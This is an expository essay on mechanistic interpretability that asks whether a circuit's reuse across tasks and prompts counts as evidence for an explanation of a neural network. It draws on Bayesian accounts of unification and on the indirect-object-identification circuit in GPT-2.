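# Reuse of one mechanism across tasks and prompts as evidence for an interpretation of a neural network

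## Circuits, features and the problem of choosing among explanations

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts inside a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers pick a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and try to find which parts of the network cause it and what each part computes. Often several explanations pass the available tests, and some of them contradict each other. One proposed way to choose among them is to prefer the explanation whose parts also appear when the network does other tasks or processes other prompts. How strongly such reuse supports an explanation depends on what exactly recurs and how likely it was to recur anyway.

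### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call each token's vector, as it passes through the layers, the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

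Two kinds of part add to the stream. An attention head takes information from the stream at some tokens and adds it to the stream at another. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network) works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Because each part only adds to the stream, heads in the same layer operate independently of each other, and an early head's output can affect any later part. Researchers therefore treat each head or MLP block as a unit, called a component.

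A standard example is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied prompts of this form in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured how well the model does the task by the gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, which averaged 3.56.

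A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that a researcher believes produce a given behaviour. For the Mary prompt, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that together detect the repeated name and copy the other name to the output.

Features allow a finer description of a network. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, and a feature is a direction in those activations that is meant to stand for one concept. Researchers find features by training a dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large set. A feature active on the Mary prompt might stand for "a name that has occurred before". According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), features describe what a model represents, while circuits describe how its parts interact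 across layers to produce behaviour. A circuit's nodes can also be features.

### Removing and replacing components

Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual level of the signal. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over other prompts. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the substitute kept the grammatical information but not the information about which name occurs twice.

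The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons (single units inside MLP blocks) in a small Qwen3 model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the same 12 values with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The values barely changed from one question to the next, so zeroing them had removed a steady background signal, with no sign that it had removed information about a particular city.

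Activation patching is more targeted. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example the Mary prompt with its second "John" changed to "Mary", and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the model on one prompt, replacing a single component's activation with the one saved from the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the swap to chosen connections, such as the direct path from one head to the logits. This separates a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues began with the heads that act directly on the logits and worked backwards.

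Researchers usually test a candidate circuit for faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour it reproduces when everything else in the model is disabled. If F(M) is the whole model's average logit difference and F(C) is that of the circuit alone, a faithful circuit has a small |F(M) − F(C)|. Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by disabling only the other attention heads and leaving the MLP blocks running. The circuit fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

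Faithfulness scores also depend on whether the evaluator keeps every outgoing connection of the chosen components or only the connections that the search selected. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, keeping every outgoing connection raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the smallest example of the difficulty. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If B is disabled by setting it to 0, the output still equals X, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. The same reasoning shows that {B} and {A, B} are too. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

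Intervening on A and B separately identifies the right circuit in this case. If the experimenter forces A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. But here the experimenter knew in advance which interventions would distinguish the two pathways. Finding those interventions in a large network is still an unsolved problem.

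Wang and colleagues had used a similar arrangement, two parallel circuits joined by an "or", to argue for a test they called completeness. In this test, the circuit and the full model should still agree after the same components are removed from both. Their own circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of related heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09 logits.

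Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how common such ties are. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and they asked whether the field's criteria likewise determine a unique explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could count every explanation that meets the criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

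They tested two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those with perfect accuracy, and listed every consistent way of reading each one's neurons as logic gates. The algorithm-first strategy starts from a candidate procedure, for example one that computes "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1" and then combines the results. The researcher looks for neurons that track those intermediate steps, then tests the match by setting a step to the value it would take on some other input, in both the algorithm and the network, and checking that the outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

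| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that pass in the XOR example | 85 circuits, with 535.8 readings each on average (45,543 in total) | 159 minimal mappings, from only two candidate algorithms |
| Median number as hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | from 38 to 910,000 | from 8 to 3,700 |

None of the networks of different sizes had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit-first counts in that experiment are lower bounds because the search skipped denser circuits. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either.

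The tests still rule out some explanations. In another three-neuron XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a fixed depth, and only four passed. They count two explanations as conflicting if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is placed in different neurons. The first kind of conflict is more troubling because it concerns what the network does, while the second may only mean that the network contains two working copies of the algorithm, as in the example with A and B.

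In a side experiment relevant to reuse, they trained a network of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations per gate fell as they increased the number of gates to four, then levelled off. They had expected a network that computed more gates to use its neurons more economically. Many explanations still remained, and counting them gave no reason to prefer those with shared parts.

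These results come from toy networks trained on toy tasks, so they may not carry over to language models. Méloux and colleagues moved up to a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. More recent evidence from real language models is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family for one task, copying a token from earlier in the prompt, while varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. This suggests that the many circuits were partial views of one mechanism.

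Yavuz studied individual groups of 12 neurons, using two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Patching in the 12 neurons' values from the first-step question usually switched the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that two subsets with no neuron in common could often each cause the switch on their own. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions that switched in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable, which is a more worrying result than the Pythia study's. A researcher who has found one faithful circuit therefore cannot assume that the alternatives are equivalent to it.

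### Reuse as an extra constraint

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw further criteria for choosing among explanations from the philosophy of science. One is unification, the ability of an explanation to connect disparate observations. When explanations of a network fit equally well, the unification criterion favours the one whose parts recur across behaviours. This is meant to guard against task-specific fit, where an explanation matches the model on the prompts studied but describes nothing the model does in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers do not usually give circuits extra credit for sharing components with the circuits of related tasks.

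Suppose the network in the example with A and B had a second output that simply copied A. The criterion would then break the tie between {A} and {B} in favour of {A}, because A would contribute to two behaviours. Faithfulness tests on the original output could not reveal this second use of A. The risk is that the criterion favours an incomplete explanation, since the original output also depends on B.

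The value of reuse as evidence depends on whether it is locational, meaning that the same component is important in two tasks, or functional, meaning that the component performs the same operation in both. Locational reuse is far easier to establish, since it only requires comparing two lists of heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that about 78% of the important heads were common to the Mary task and a task about the colours of objects, but they needed separate experiments to argue that the heads performed the same operation in both.

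The same component can have different functions in different tasks, and the Mary circuit itself contains an example. Induction heads are attention heads known for continuing repeated patterns, so after "A B … A" they raise the logit of "B". Wang and colleagues found induction heads in their circuit, but there the heads' output gave later heads the position of the first "John". *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) produced such a shift by experiment. It held the facts in a prompt fixed and altered an early activation so that the model switched from one question about those facts to another. The same heads then responded to different facts and influenced later components differently.

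Reuse across tasks also differs from reuse across prompts of one task. If the same heads matter when the names or wording of the prompt change, the circuit at least describes the task and not just a few sentences. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call this property consistency and distinguish it from specificity, the degree to which removing a task's circuit harms that task more than others. Reuse across tasks supports the larger claim that the model has a general-purpose operation, but a component that matters for almost everything would recur across tasks too.

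The two kinds of reuse may not occur together, even within one set of heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give a task as an instruction with prompts that show it through examples. On average, 73% of the heads that the study associated with a task were the same for both prompt styles. Similar tasks also shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. A head that served several tasks often produced a different output for each.

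## The argument from unification

The preference for explanations with recurring parts is much older than neural networks. In the 1840s the philosopher William Whewell described the "consilience of inductions", in which a hypothesis framed to explain one class of facts also explains a different class. His best-known example was Newton's inverse-square law of gravity, which explained Kepler's third law of planetary motion and also the first and second, although nobody had seen a connection between the laws. Whewell wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence".

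Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, stress that for Whewell the agreement had to be unexpected. Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), points out that Whewell also had in mind hypotheses with adjustable quantities, which a scientist sets from one class of facts and then checks against another. Newton's argument worked this way. If the sun pulls on every planet with a force proportional to some power of the distance, the way the planets' periods grow with distance gives an estimate of −2 for that power. The fact that their orbits hardly rotate gives the same estimate.

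In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that scientific explanation is essentially unification. He held that science increases understanding by "reducing the total number of independent phenomena that we have to accept" as given. Philip Kitcher, in work from 1981 and 1989, counted patterns of argument instead of phenomena. He held that the best system of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. A pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Darwin's template, for example, is roughly that a trait spread because the organisms that had it left more offspring, and biologists can fill it in for many traits.

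Kitcher also required the patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. Otherwise "it happened because God willed it" would unify everything. The claim that a component "matters for the task" has the same weakness, because a researcher could make it about any component and any task. The claim that "this head copies a name from earlier in the prompt" is much more stringent.

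These accounts share the idea that a unifying hypothesis traces several phenomena back to one explanatory basis, as Blanchard notes in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (2018). Margaret Morrison objected in *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000) that a theory can unify phenomena without explaining them. Her examples include Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which brought light, electricity and magnetism under one set of equations. Maxwell used a general mathematical formalism that left open what physical mechanism carried the waves. An interpretation of a network can have the same problem. Describing two tasks as "copying a word from earlier" unifies them, but two unrelated sets of heads might do the copying. The unification criterion therefore has to require shared parts of the network, not just a shared description.

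### Why unification might be evidence

Even if unification makes for good explanations, it may not be a reason to believe them. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, reports that Bas van Fraassen classed unification as a pragmatic virtue, a reason to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. Thomas Kuhn took a similar view of the choice between Copernicus's sun-centred system and Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Both used more than thirty circles and predicted equally well, so Kuhn thought the first astronomers to choose between them could only go by taste. Copernicus's supporters had appealed to the economy of nature. His pupil Rheticus compared God to a clockmaker who leaves out superfluous wheels, but supported the comparison with little more than appeals to authority.

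Myrvold argued that unification can be ordinary evidence, with no assumption that nature is economical. His analysis is Bayesian, which means that it treats degrees of belief as probabilities and updates them as evidence comes in. Take two observations, e₁ and e₂. Their mutual information is

I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [ P(e₁ and e₂) / (P(e₁) × P(e₂)) ]

This is zero if the observations are independent, and positive if learning one makes the other more probable. Now calculate the same quantity on the assumption that some hypothesis h is true, and write it I(e₁, e₂ | h). The degree to which h unifies the observations is the difference:

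U = I(e₁, e₂ | h) − I(e₁, e₂)

Bayes' theorem then gives the support that both observations together lend to h:

log₂ [P(h | e₁ and e₂) / P(h)] = log₂ [P(h | e₁) / P(h)] + log₂ [P(h | e₂) / P(h)] + U

The first two terms on the right are the support from each observation alone. The third is the degree of unification. It follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so a Bayesian does not have to add a bonus for unified theories.

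Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, illustrates the formula with two reports of ten coin flips, both of which read HHHTTHTHHT. If both reports describe the same ten flips of one fair coin, the probability of this pair is 1 in 1,024. If they describe separate flips of two fair coins, it is (1/1,024)², or about one in a million. Neither report alone favours either hypothesis, but together they favour the single coin by a factor of 1,024, all of which comes from U.

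Planetary motion is a more realistic example. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the sky, and every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. In a sun-centred system, this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars, so each period fixes the other, given the length of the Earth's year: 1.88 / (1.88 − 1) = 2.14. In a basic Earth-centred system, a large circle produces the first period and a separate small circle, the epicycle, produces the second, and nothing in the system connects the two. The pair of measurements therefore supports the sun-centred system more strongly, even if each measurement alone supports both systems equally. An interpretability researcher who fits a separate explanation to each task is much like an astronomer who gives each planet its own epicycle.

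The unification term is zero when a hypothesis h is specific enough to entail both observations, because each then has probability 1 given h and neither can make the other more probable. Myrvold therefore applies the analysis to general hypotheses whose numerical values are not yet fixed, and a fully specified system gets its advantage from the general hypothesis it is an instance of. In a network, the corresponding hypothesis would be that a certain head copies names in every task that requires it, with the other tasks still to be examined. Two circuit descriptions that a researcher wrote separately and then joined do not become a unified hypothesis just because they list some of the same heads.

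### Common origins, coincidences and surprise

The one-coin hypothesis makes each report informative about the other and gives both a common origin. Myrvold separates these two properties because either can occur without the other. For example, two observations may concern independent aspects of the same source, so that one does not help to predict the other. In a network, a head might matter in two tasks but have unrelated functions in them. Myrvold argues that, on a Bayesian analysis, a common origin adds support only to the extent that it makes the observations informative about each other.

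Marc Lange objected in 2004 that this gets the source of the support wrong. His example was Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta, which connected several apparently unrelated effects. A rival hypothesis is that light is not quantised but, by coincidence, always behaves as if it were. Both hypotheses make the effects equally informative about each other, so both have the same U. Lange thought that the evidence still supports Einstein's hypothesis more, because only Einstein's explains anything.

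Myrvold replies that the two hypotheses gain equally from the evidence but start with different probabilities. The hypothesis that two separate coins were flipped and happened to match gains the same factor of 1,024 as the one-coin hypothesis. But before the evidence it was 1,024 times less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, so the evidence only makes it as probable as that hypothesis. A coincidence hypothesis ends up implausible because it started out implausible, and no extra credit for explanation is needed.

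Lange's other example, about medical diagnosis, is harder for Myrvold's formula. In Blanchard's version, a patient has pleuritis and a facial rash. Lupus can cause both. The patient may instead have two unrelated conditions, flu, which can cause the pleuritis, and Bloom's syndrome, which can cause the rash. If the doctor assumes lupus, the rash does not make the pleuritis more likely. The same is true if the doctor assumes flu and Bloom's syndrome. U is therefore equal for the two diagnoses, even though lupus seems the better one.

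Blanchard locates the advantage in the prior probability. If each of the three diseases affected one person in 1,000, to take round numbers, lupus would have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, while the combination of two independent diseases would have a prior of one in a million. Blanchard turns this into a general formula. Let x₁ and x₂ be the explanations that a hypothesis h gives for the two observations. Then

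log₂ P(h) = log₂ P(x₁) + log₂ P(x₂) + I(x₁, x₂)

If x₁ and x₂ are independent, the last term is zero and the improbability of both explanations counts in full against the hypothesis. If they are the same explanation, the last term cancels the second improbability, so only the first counts. A unifying hypothesis therefore has a higher prior probability than its rival, provided that its separate explanations are as plausible as the rival's.

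The proviso matters because, as Myrvold notes, the doctor should diagnose two diseases if the single disease is rare enough and the other two are common enough. He rejects any general rule that unified hypotheses deserve higher priors. Ptolemy, for instance, had what he took to be good physical reasons to deny that the Earth moves, so it was reasonable for him to give sun-centred systems a low prior. Myrvold allows at most that looking for a common origin can be a useful shortcut for people who cannot work out the probabilities.

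A doctor should not assume that one disease is a more likely explanation than two without knowing how common the diseases are. Likewise, interpretability researchers should not assume that one mechanism for two tasks is more likely than a separate mechanism for each without knowing how often training produces each arrangement. They can find this out by experiment.

Castellani and colleagues identify another source of support, which depends on how surprising it is that a unified theory exists at all. Let T be the hypothesis that the true theory of some domain is unified, and let s be the probability that a unified theory would fit the known data even if the true theory were not unified. After scientists find a unified theory that fits,

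P(T | discovery) = P(T) / [P(T) + (1 − P(T)) × s]

Their clearest example comes from particle physics. In grand unified theories, three of the fundamental forces are aspects of a single force. Such a theory is possible only if the known particles fall into certain groupings, and the chance of this happening by accident was about 3%. If a physicist gave grand unification a prior probability of 3%, learning that the particles fit would raise it to 49%. If the particles had been certain to fit whether or not the theory was true (s = 1), the probability would have stayed at 3%.

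They use conspiracy theories to show how unification can be worthless. A conspiracy theory traces many facts to one origin, but its author has so much freedom that some such theory could connect almost any facts, so s is close to 1. They make a similar point about the spread of the Indo-European languages, which some researchers attributed to the expansion of farming and others to horse riding. Both were attractive unified accounts, but the evidence was so loose that someone was likely to find one like them whether or not it was true. Later genetic studies have pointed to a more complicated history.

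Circuit researchers have plenty of this freedom, since they choose the tasks to compare, the ablation method, and how large an effect a component must have to count as important. If some reasonable combination of these choices would show shared components between almost any two tasks, finding them is unsurprising and gives very little support to an interpretation.

In *Discussion*, Forster accepted that Myrvold had captured an important feature of unified theories, but argued that its value is easier to understand as predictive accuracy than as Bayesian confirmation. In earlier work with Elliott Sober, he had linked unity to overfitting, which happens when a flexible model matches the random errors in its data and then predicts new data badly. Unified models overfit less because they have fewer adjustable quantities. Myrvold replied to that earlier work that protection against overfitting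 matters less as data become more plentiful and precise, while the support from unification remains. For interpretability, both views lead to much the same experiment, which is to fix the explanation on one task and see how well it predicts the results on another.

### The argument for networks

For neural networks, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks tend to reuse real mechanisms.
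2. The parts of a task-specific fit tend not to recur in other tasks.
3. So if the parts of an explanation do recur, this favours the view that it describes a real mechanism.

A real mechanism here is a set of operations that the network actually performs to produce the behaviour.

The premise about reuse resembles Rheticus's economical clockmaker, but it has more support. A transformer has a fixed number of components, and one training process shapes all of them for every task. Later components can also use any earlier component's output through the residual stream, whatever the task. These features make reuse possible and give some reason to expect training to favour it, but they do not guarantee it. The strongest evidence against the premise would be networks that solve the same subproblem with separate components in different tasks. If this were common, real mechanisms would often fail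 to recur, and the criterion would count against true explanations. Recurrence would also be weaker evidence when it did occur.

Several kinds of evidence could undermine the premise about task-specific fits, including frequent overlap between circuits that have no mechanism in common. Large circuits in a small model will share some heads by chance, and components that matter for almost any task will appear in wrong explanations as easily as in right ones.

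Agreement between tasks can also come from an error in the method. When a researcher uses the same procedure on two tasks, any bias in it can produce the same result twice. If other tasks relied on the steady background signal in Yavuz's 12 neurons, for example, zeroing them would make them look important there too, and a researcher might conclude that the model had a general mechanism for recalling facts. The agreement would come partly from the ablation method. A researcher could test for this by repeating the comparison with a different method, such as activation patching, or by running the same procedure on tasks that should have nothing in common.

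Even if both premises hold, reuse supports only claims about the parts and functions that recur. Locational reuse alone does not support a claim about what a head does, and if an experiment found the head doing something else in the second task, the recurrence would no longer support the explanation. If 5 heads of a 26-head circuit reappear in another task, the claims about the other 21 are no better supported than before.

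An explanation can also fall between "real mechanism" and "task-specific fit" by being correct about part of a mechanism and leaving out the rest, as {A} did in the two-node example. Recurrence can help distinguish a partly correct explanation from an artefact, but it cannot show that the explanation is complete.

### A worked example

How much recurrence should change a researcher's mind depends on the ratio of two probabilities:

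new odds = old odds × P(parts recur | real mechanism) / P(parts recur | task-specific fit)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the parts of a real mechanism have a 0.8 probability of recurring in a related task, while those of a task-specific fit have a 0.05 probability. Recurrence then multiplies the odds of a real mechanism against a task-specific fit by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. If generic components raise the second probability to 0.6, recurrence multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33.

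| Probability that a task-specific fit recurs | Effect on the odds if the parts recur | Probability of a real mechanism, starting from 50% | Effect on the odds if they do not recur | Probability of a real mechanism, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | multiplied by 16 | 94% | divided by 4.75 | 17% |
| 0.6 | multiplied by 1.33 | 57% | divided by 2 | 33% |

The first figure is 0.8 in both rows. A researcher could be right that networks reuse their mechanisms and still learn almost nothing from a case of reuse. In the second row, a failure to recur is more informative than a recurrence because it halves the odds.

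These factors can be converted to differences in Myrvold's U if the two explanations fit the original task equally well and make the second task's result equally likely when the original task's result is ignored. A factor of 16 is then a difference of 4 bits, the same as four matching coin flips, and a factor of 1.33 is a difference of 0.4 bits. If a component is generic, its importance in one task is also informative about its importance in the next. The generic hypothesis therefore unifies the observations nearly as well as a shared mechanism would, so the observations give little evidence for one over the other.

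Adding more tasks does not necessarily help, because results on different tasks may not be independent. If they were, three recurrences would multiply the odds by 4,096 in the first row and by about 2.4 in the second. But a generic component recurs in every task for the same reason, so recurrences after the first add little or no evidence.

Selective reporting also weakens the evidence, even when generic components are rare. Suppose a researcher compares a circuit with 20 other tasks and reports only that its parts recurred in at least one. If a task-specific fit has a 0.05 probability of matching each task, and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of matching at least one. A real mechanism is almost certain to match at least one, so the report multiplies the odds in favor of a real mechanism by about 1.6 instead of 16. Reporting all 20 results would be much more useful, because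 the parts of a real mechanism should recur in about 16 of the tasks and those of a fit in about one.

### Unification among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework is a set of criteria for choosing among explanations. They were motivated partly by a case in which two research groups studying the same algorithmic task produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true, so they side with those who treat unification as evidence. They draw the virtues from four accounts of explanation: a Bayesian one, Kuhn's, one based on the work of the physicist David Deutsch, and one that emphasises general laws.

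To qualify as a candidate, an explanation must, among other conditions, describe a causal mechanism inside the model and make testable predictions. This largely answers Morrison's objection, since a unifying description that describes no mechanism does not qualify. The virtues then help to choose among the remaining candidates.

Two of the virtues concern unity. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation E accounts for the observations together than one by one:

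co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Unification is the average of this quantity over the data that researchers might observe. Co-explanation is the same as Myrvold's mutual information given a hypothesis, but Myrvold then subtracts the mutual information that the observations had without the hypothesis. This doesn't affect a comparison of two explanations, because the same amount is subtracted from both. It does matter when an explanation is considered alone, because results on two very similar tasks will be informative about each other under almost any explanation, and a high co-explanation score would then mean little.

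Ayonrinde and Jaburi name simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the virtues that matter most for choosing between explanations, and do not include unification among them. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that were not available when the researcher formed it, so a circuit found on one task and then confirmed on another would earn credit for fruitfulness. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it would lose more in accuracy than they gain in simplicity. This criterion counts against fixing a circuit by adding a component for each new task.

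Ayonrinde and Jaburi list unification among their three priorities for the field and among the virtues that current methods often neglect. They rate circuit explanations poorly on unification because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time. Trained dictionaries have some co-explanatory power, since one set of features has to account for every activation at a given layer. But researchers can enlarge the dictionary or let more features be active at once, often without clear justification, which makes a good fit easier to obtain and less impressive. As an example of the unification they hope for, Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that models use induction heads in many tasks.

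Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formulas are difficult to apply to circuits as researchers now describe them. Calculating co-explanation requires the probability of each observation given the explanation, which a list of heads and their functions does not provide. They assess existing methods with three grades, from good to poor, instead of the formulas. Their framework also does not estimate how often the parts of a mistaken explanation recur. In the worked example, this frequency determined whether the odds were multiplied by 16 or raised by a third. They cite work in the philosophy of science for the claim that the virtues indicate truth. That work can support a general preference for unified theories, but researchers have to measure how often wrong circuits overlap in actual networks.

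## The indirect-object-identification circuit in a second task

Wang and colleagues assigned a function to every head in their circuit for the Mary task, so anyone who finds the same heads used in another task can check whether they have the same functions there. Merullo and colleagues did this for a task in which the model must name the colour of an object.

### How the circuit processes one sentence

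The full name of the Mary task is indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Mary is the indirect object because she receives the drink, and John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token, and a key and a value vector at every token so far. It gives the most attention to the tokens whose keys best match the query. It then adds an attention-weighted average of the values to the residual stream at the current token. Earlier heads can change which tokens a later head attends to, by changing its queries and keys, or what it copies from those tokens, by changing its values.

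The circuit first detects the repetition at the second "John". Three duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads obtain the same information indirectly. Two previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" to the next word, "went", and the induction heads use it to find that position.

At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and read the information that earlier heads wrote there. They pass it to the queries of three name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. A name mover raises the logit of whatever name it attends to, so the model outputs "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. The name was among the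 top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The inhibition heads transmit two kinds of information: which name occurred twice, and where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, for example with the two names swapped. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 × p + 0.99 × t

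where p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name information is correct, unrelated or reversed. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the logit difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". A signal about position could be useful in many tasks, because it does not depend on what the word at that position is.

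Two negative name movers work against the correct answer by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general function for one of them. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of a second "love". McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this operation, and what remained reproduced 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text. This is evidence that the head serves the same function across far more than two tasks.

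The other eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers, which matter mainly when the regular ones are missing.

If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

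### The colour task

Merullo and colleagues (ICLR 2024) compared this circuit with the one for the Colored Objects task. A typical prompt gives a solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and asks what colour the pencil is. The task has little in common grammatically with the Mary task, but both require the model to pick one of several words from the prompt and repeat it.

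GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so the study used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Even this model gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always named one of the three colours on the table, and picking one of them at random would have scored 33%.

They first repeated Wang and colleagues' analysis on GPT-2 Medium, which chose the right name in all 1,000 prompts. They found the same kinds of heads, but here the negative mover, head 19.1 (layer 19, head 1, counting from zero), helps the model answer correctly. It attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, and it had a larger direct effect on the answer than any other head.

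For the colour task, they used path patching between prompts that differed only in which object the question was about, again working backwards from the logits. The two circuits compare as follows.

| Stage | Mary task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads find the earlier mention of the subject | Largely the same heads find the earlier mention of the object |
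| Directing the movers | Three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Three content-gatherer heads steer them towards the right colour |
| Producing the answer | Mover heads copy a name, and head 19.1 lowers the logit of the wrong one | Largely the same mover heads copy a colour, and head 19.1 has little effect |

The content-gatherer heads attend from the end of the prompt to the question, especially to the name of the object. When Merullo and colleagues blocked this attention, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance. Blocking it in three randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%. This is good evidence that the content gatherers carry the information about which object the question concerns.

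The two circuits share 25 heads. Four others are only in the Mary circuit (three inhibition heads and the negative mover), and three are only in the colour circuit (the content gatherers). The overlap is therefore 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. This measure, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both circuits, is called the Jaccard index.

The overlap figure depends on which heads count as part of a circuit. Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% at each stage of path patching, which they judged the smallest share that would include the relevant heads for both tasks. They acknowledge that the field has no settled way to measure overlap, and they did not estimate how much would arise by chance.

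### The repair experiment

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task but do not help. They attend to all three colours on the table, and to the answer to the solved example, without attending more to the wrong colours. Patching in their activations from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%, so they were slightly harmful. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means that a head is inactive.

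The Mary circuit implies that if the inhibition heads attended only to the two wrong colours, the movers would attend less to those colours and the model would make fewer mistakes. To test this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

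The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters used the right answer to choose which tokens the heads attended to. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was bound to improve accuracy, whatever the rest of the circuit does.

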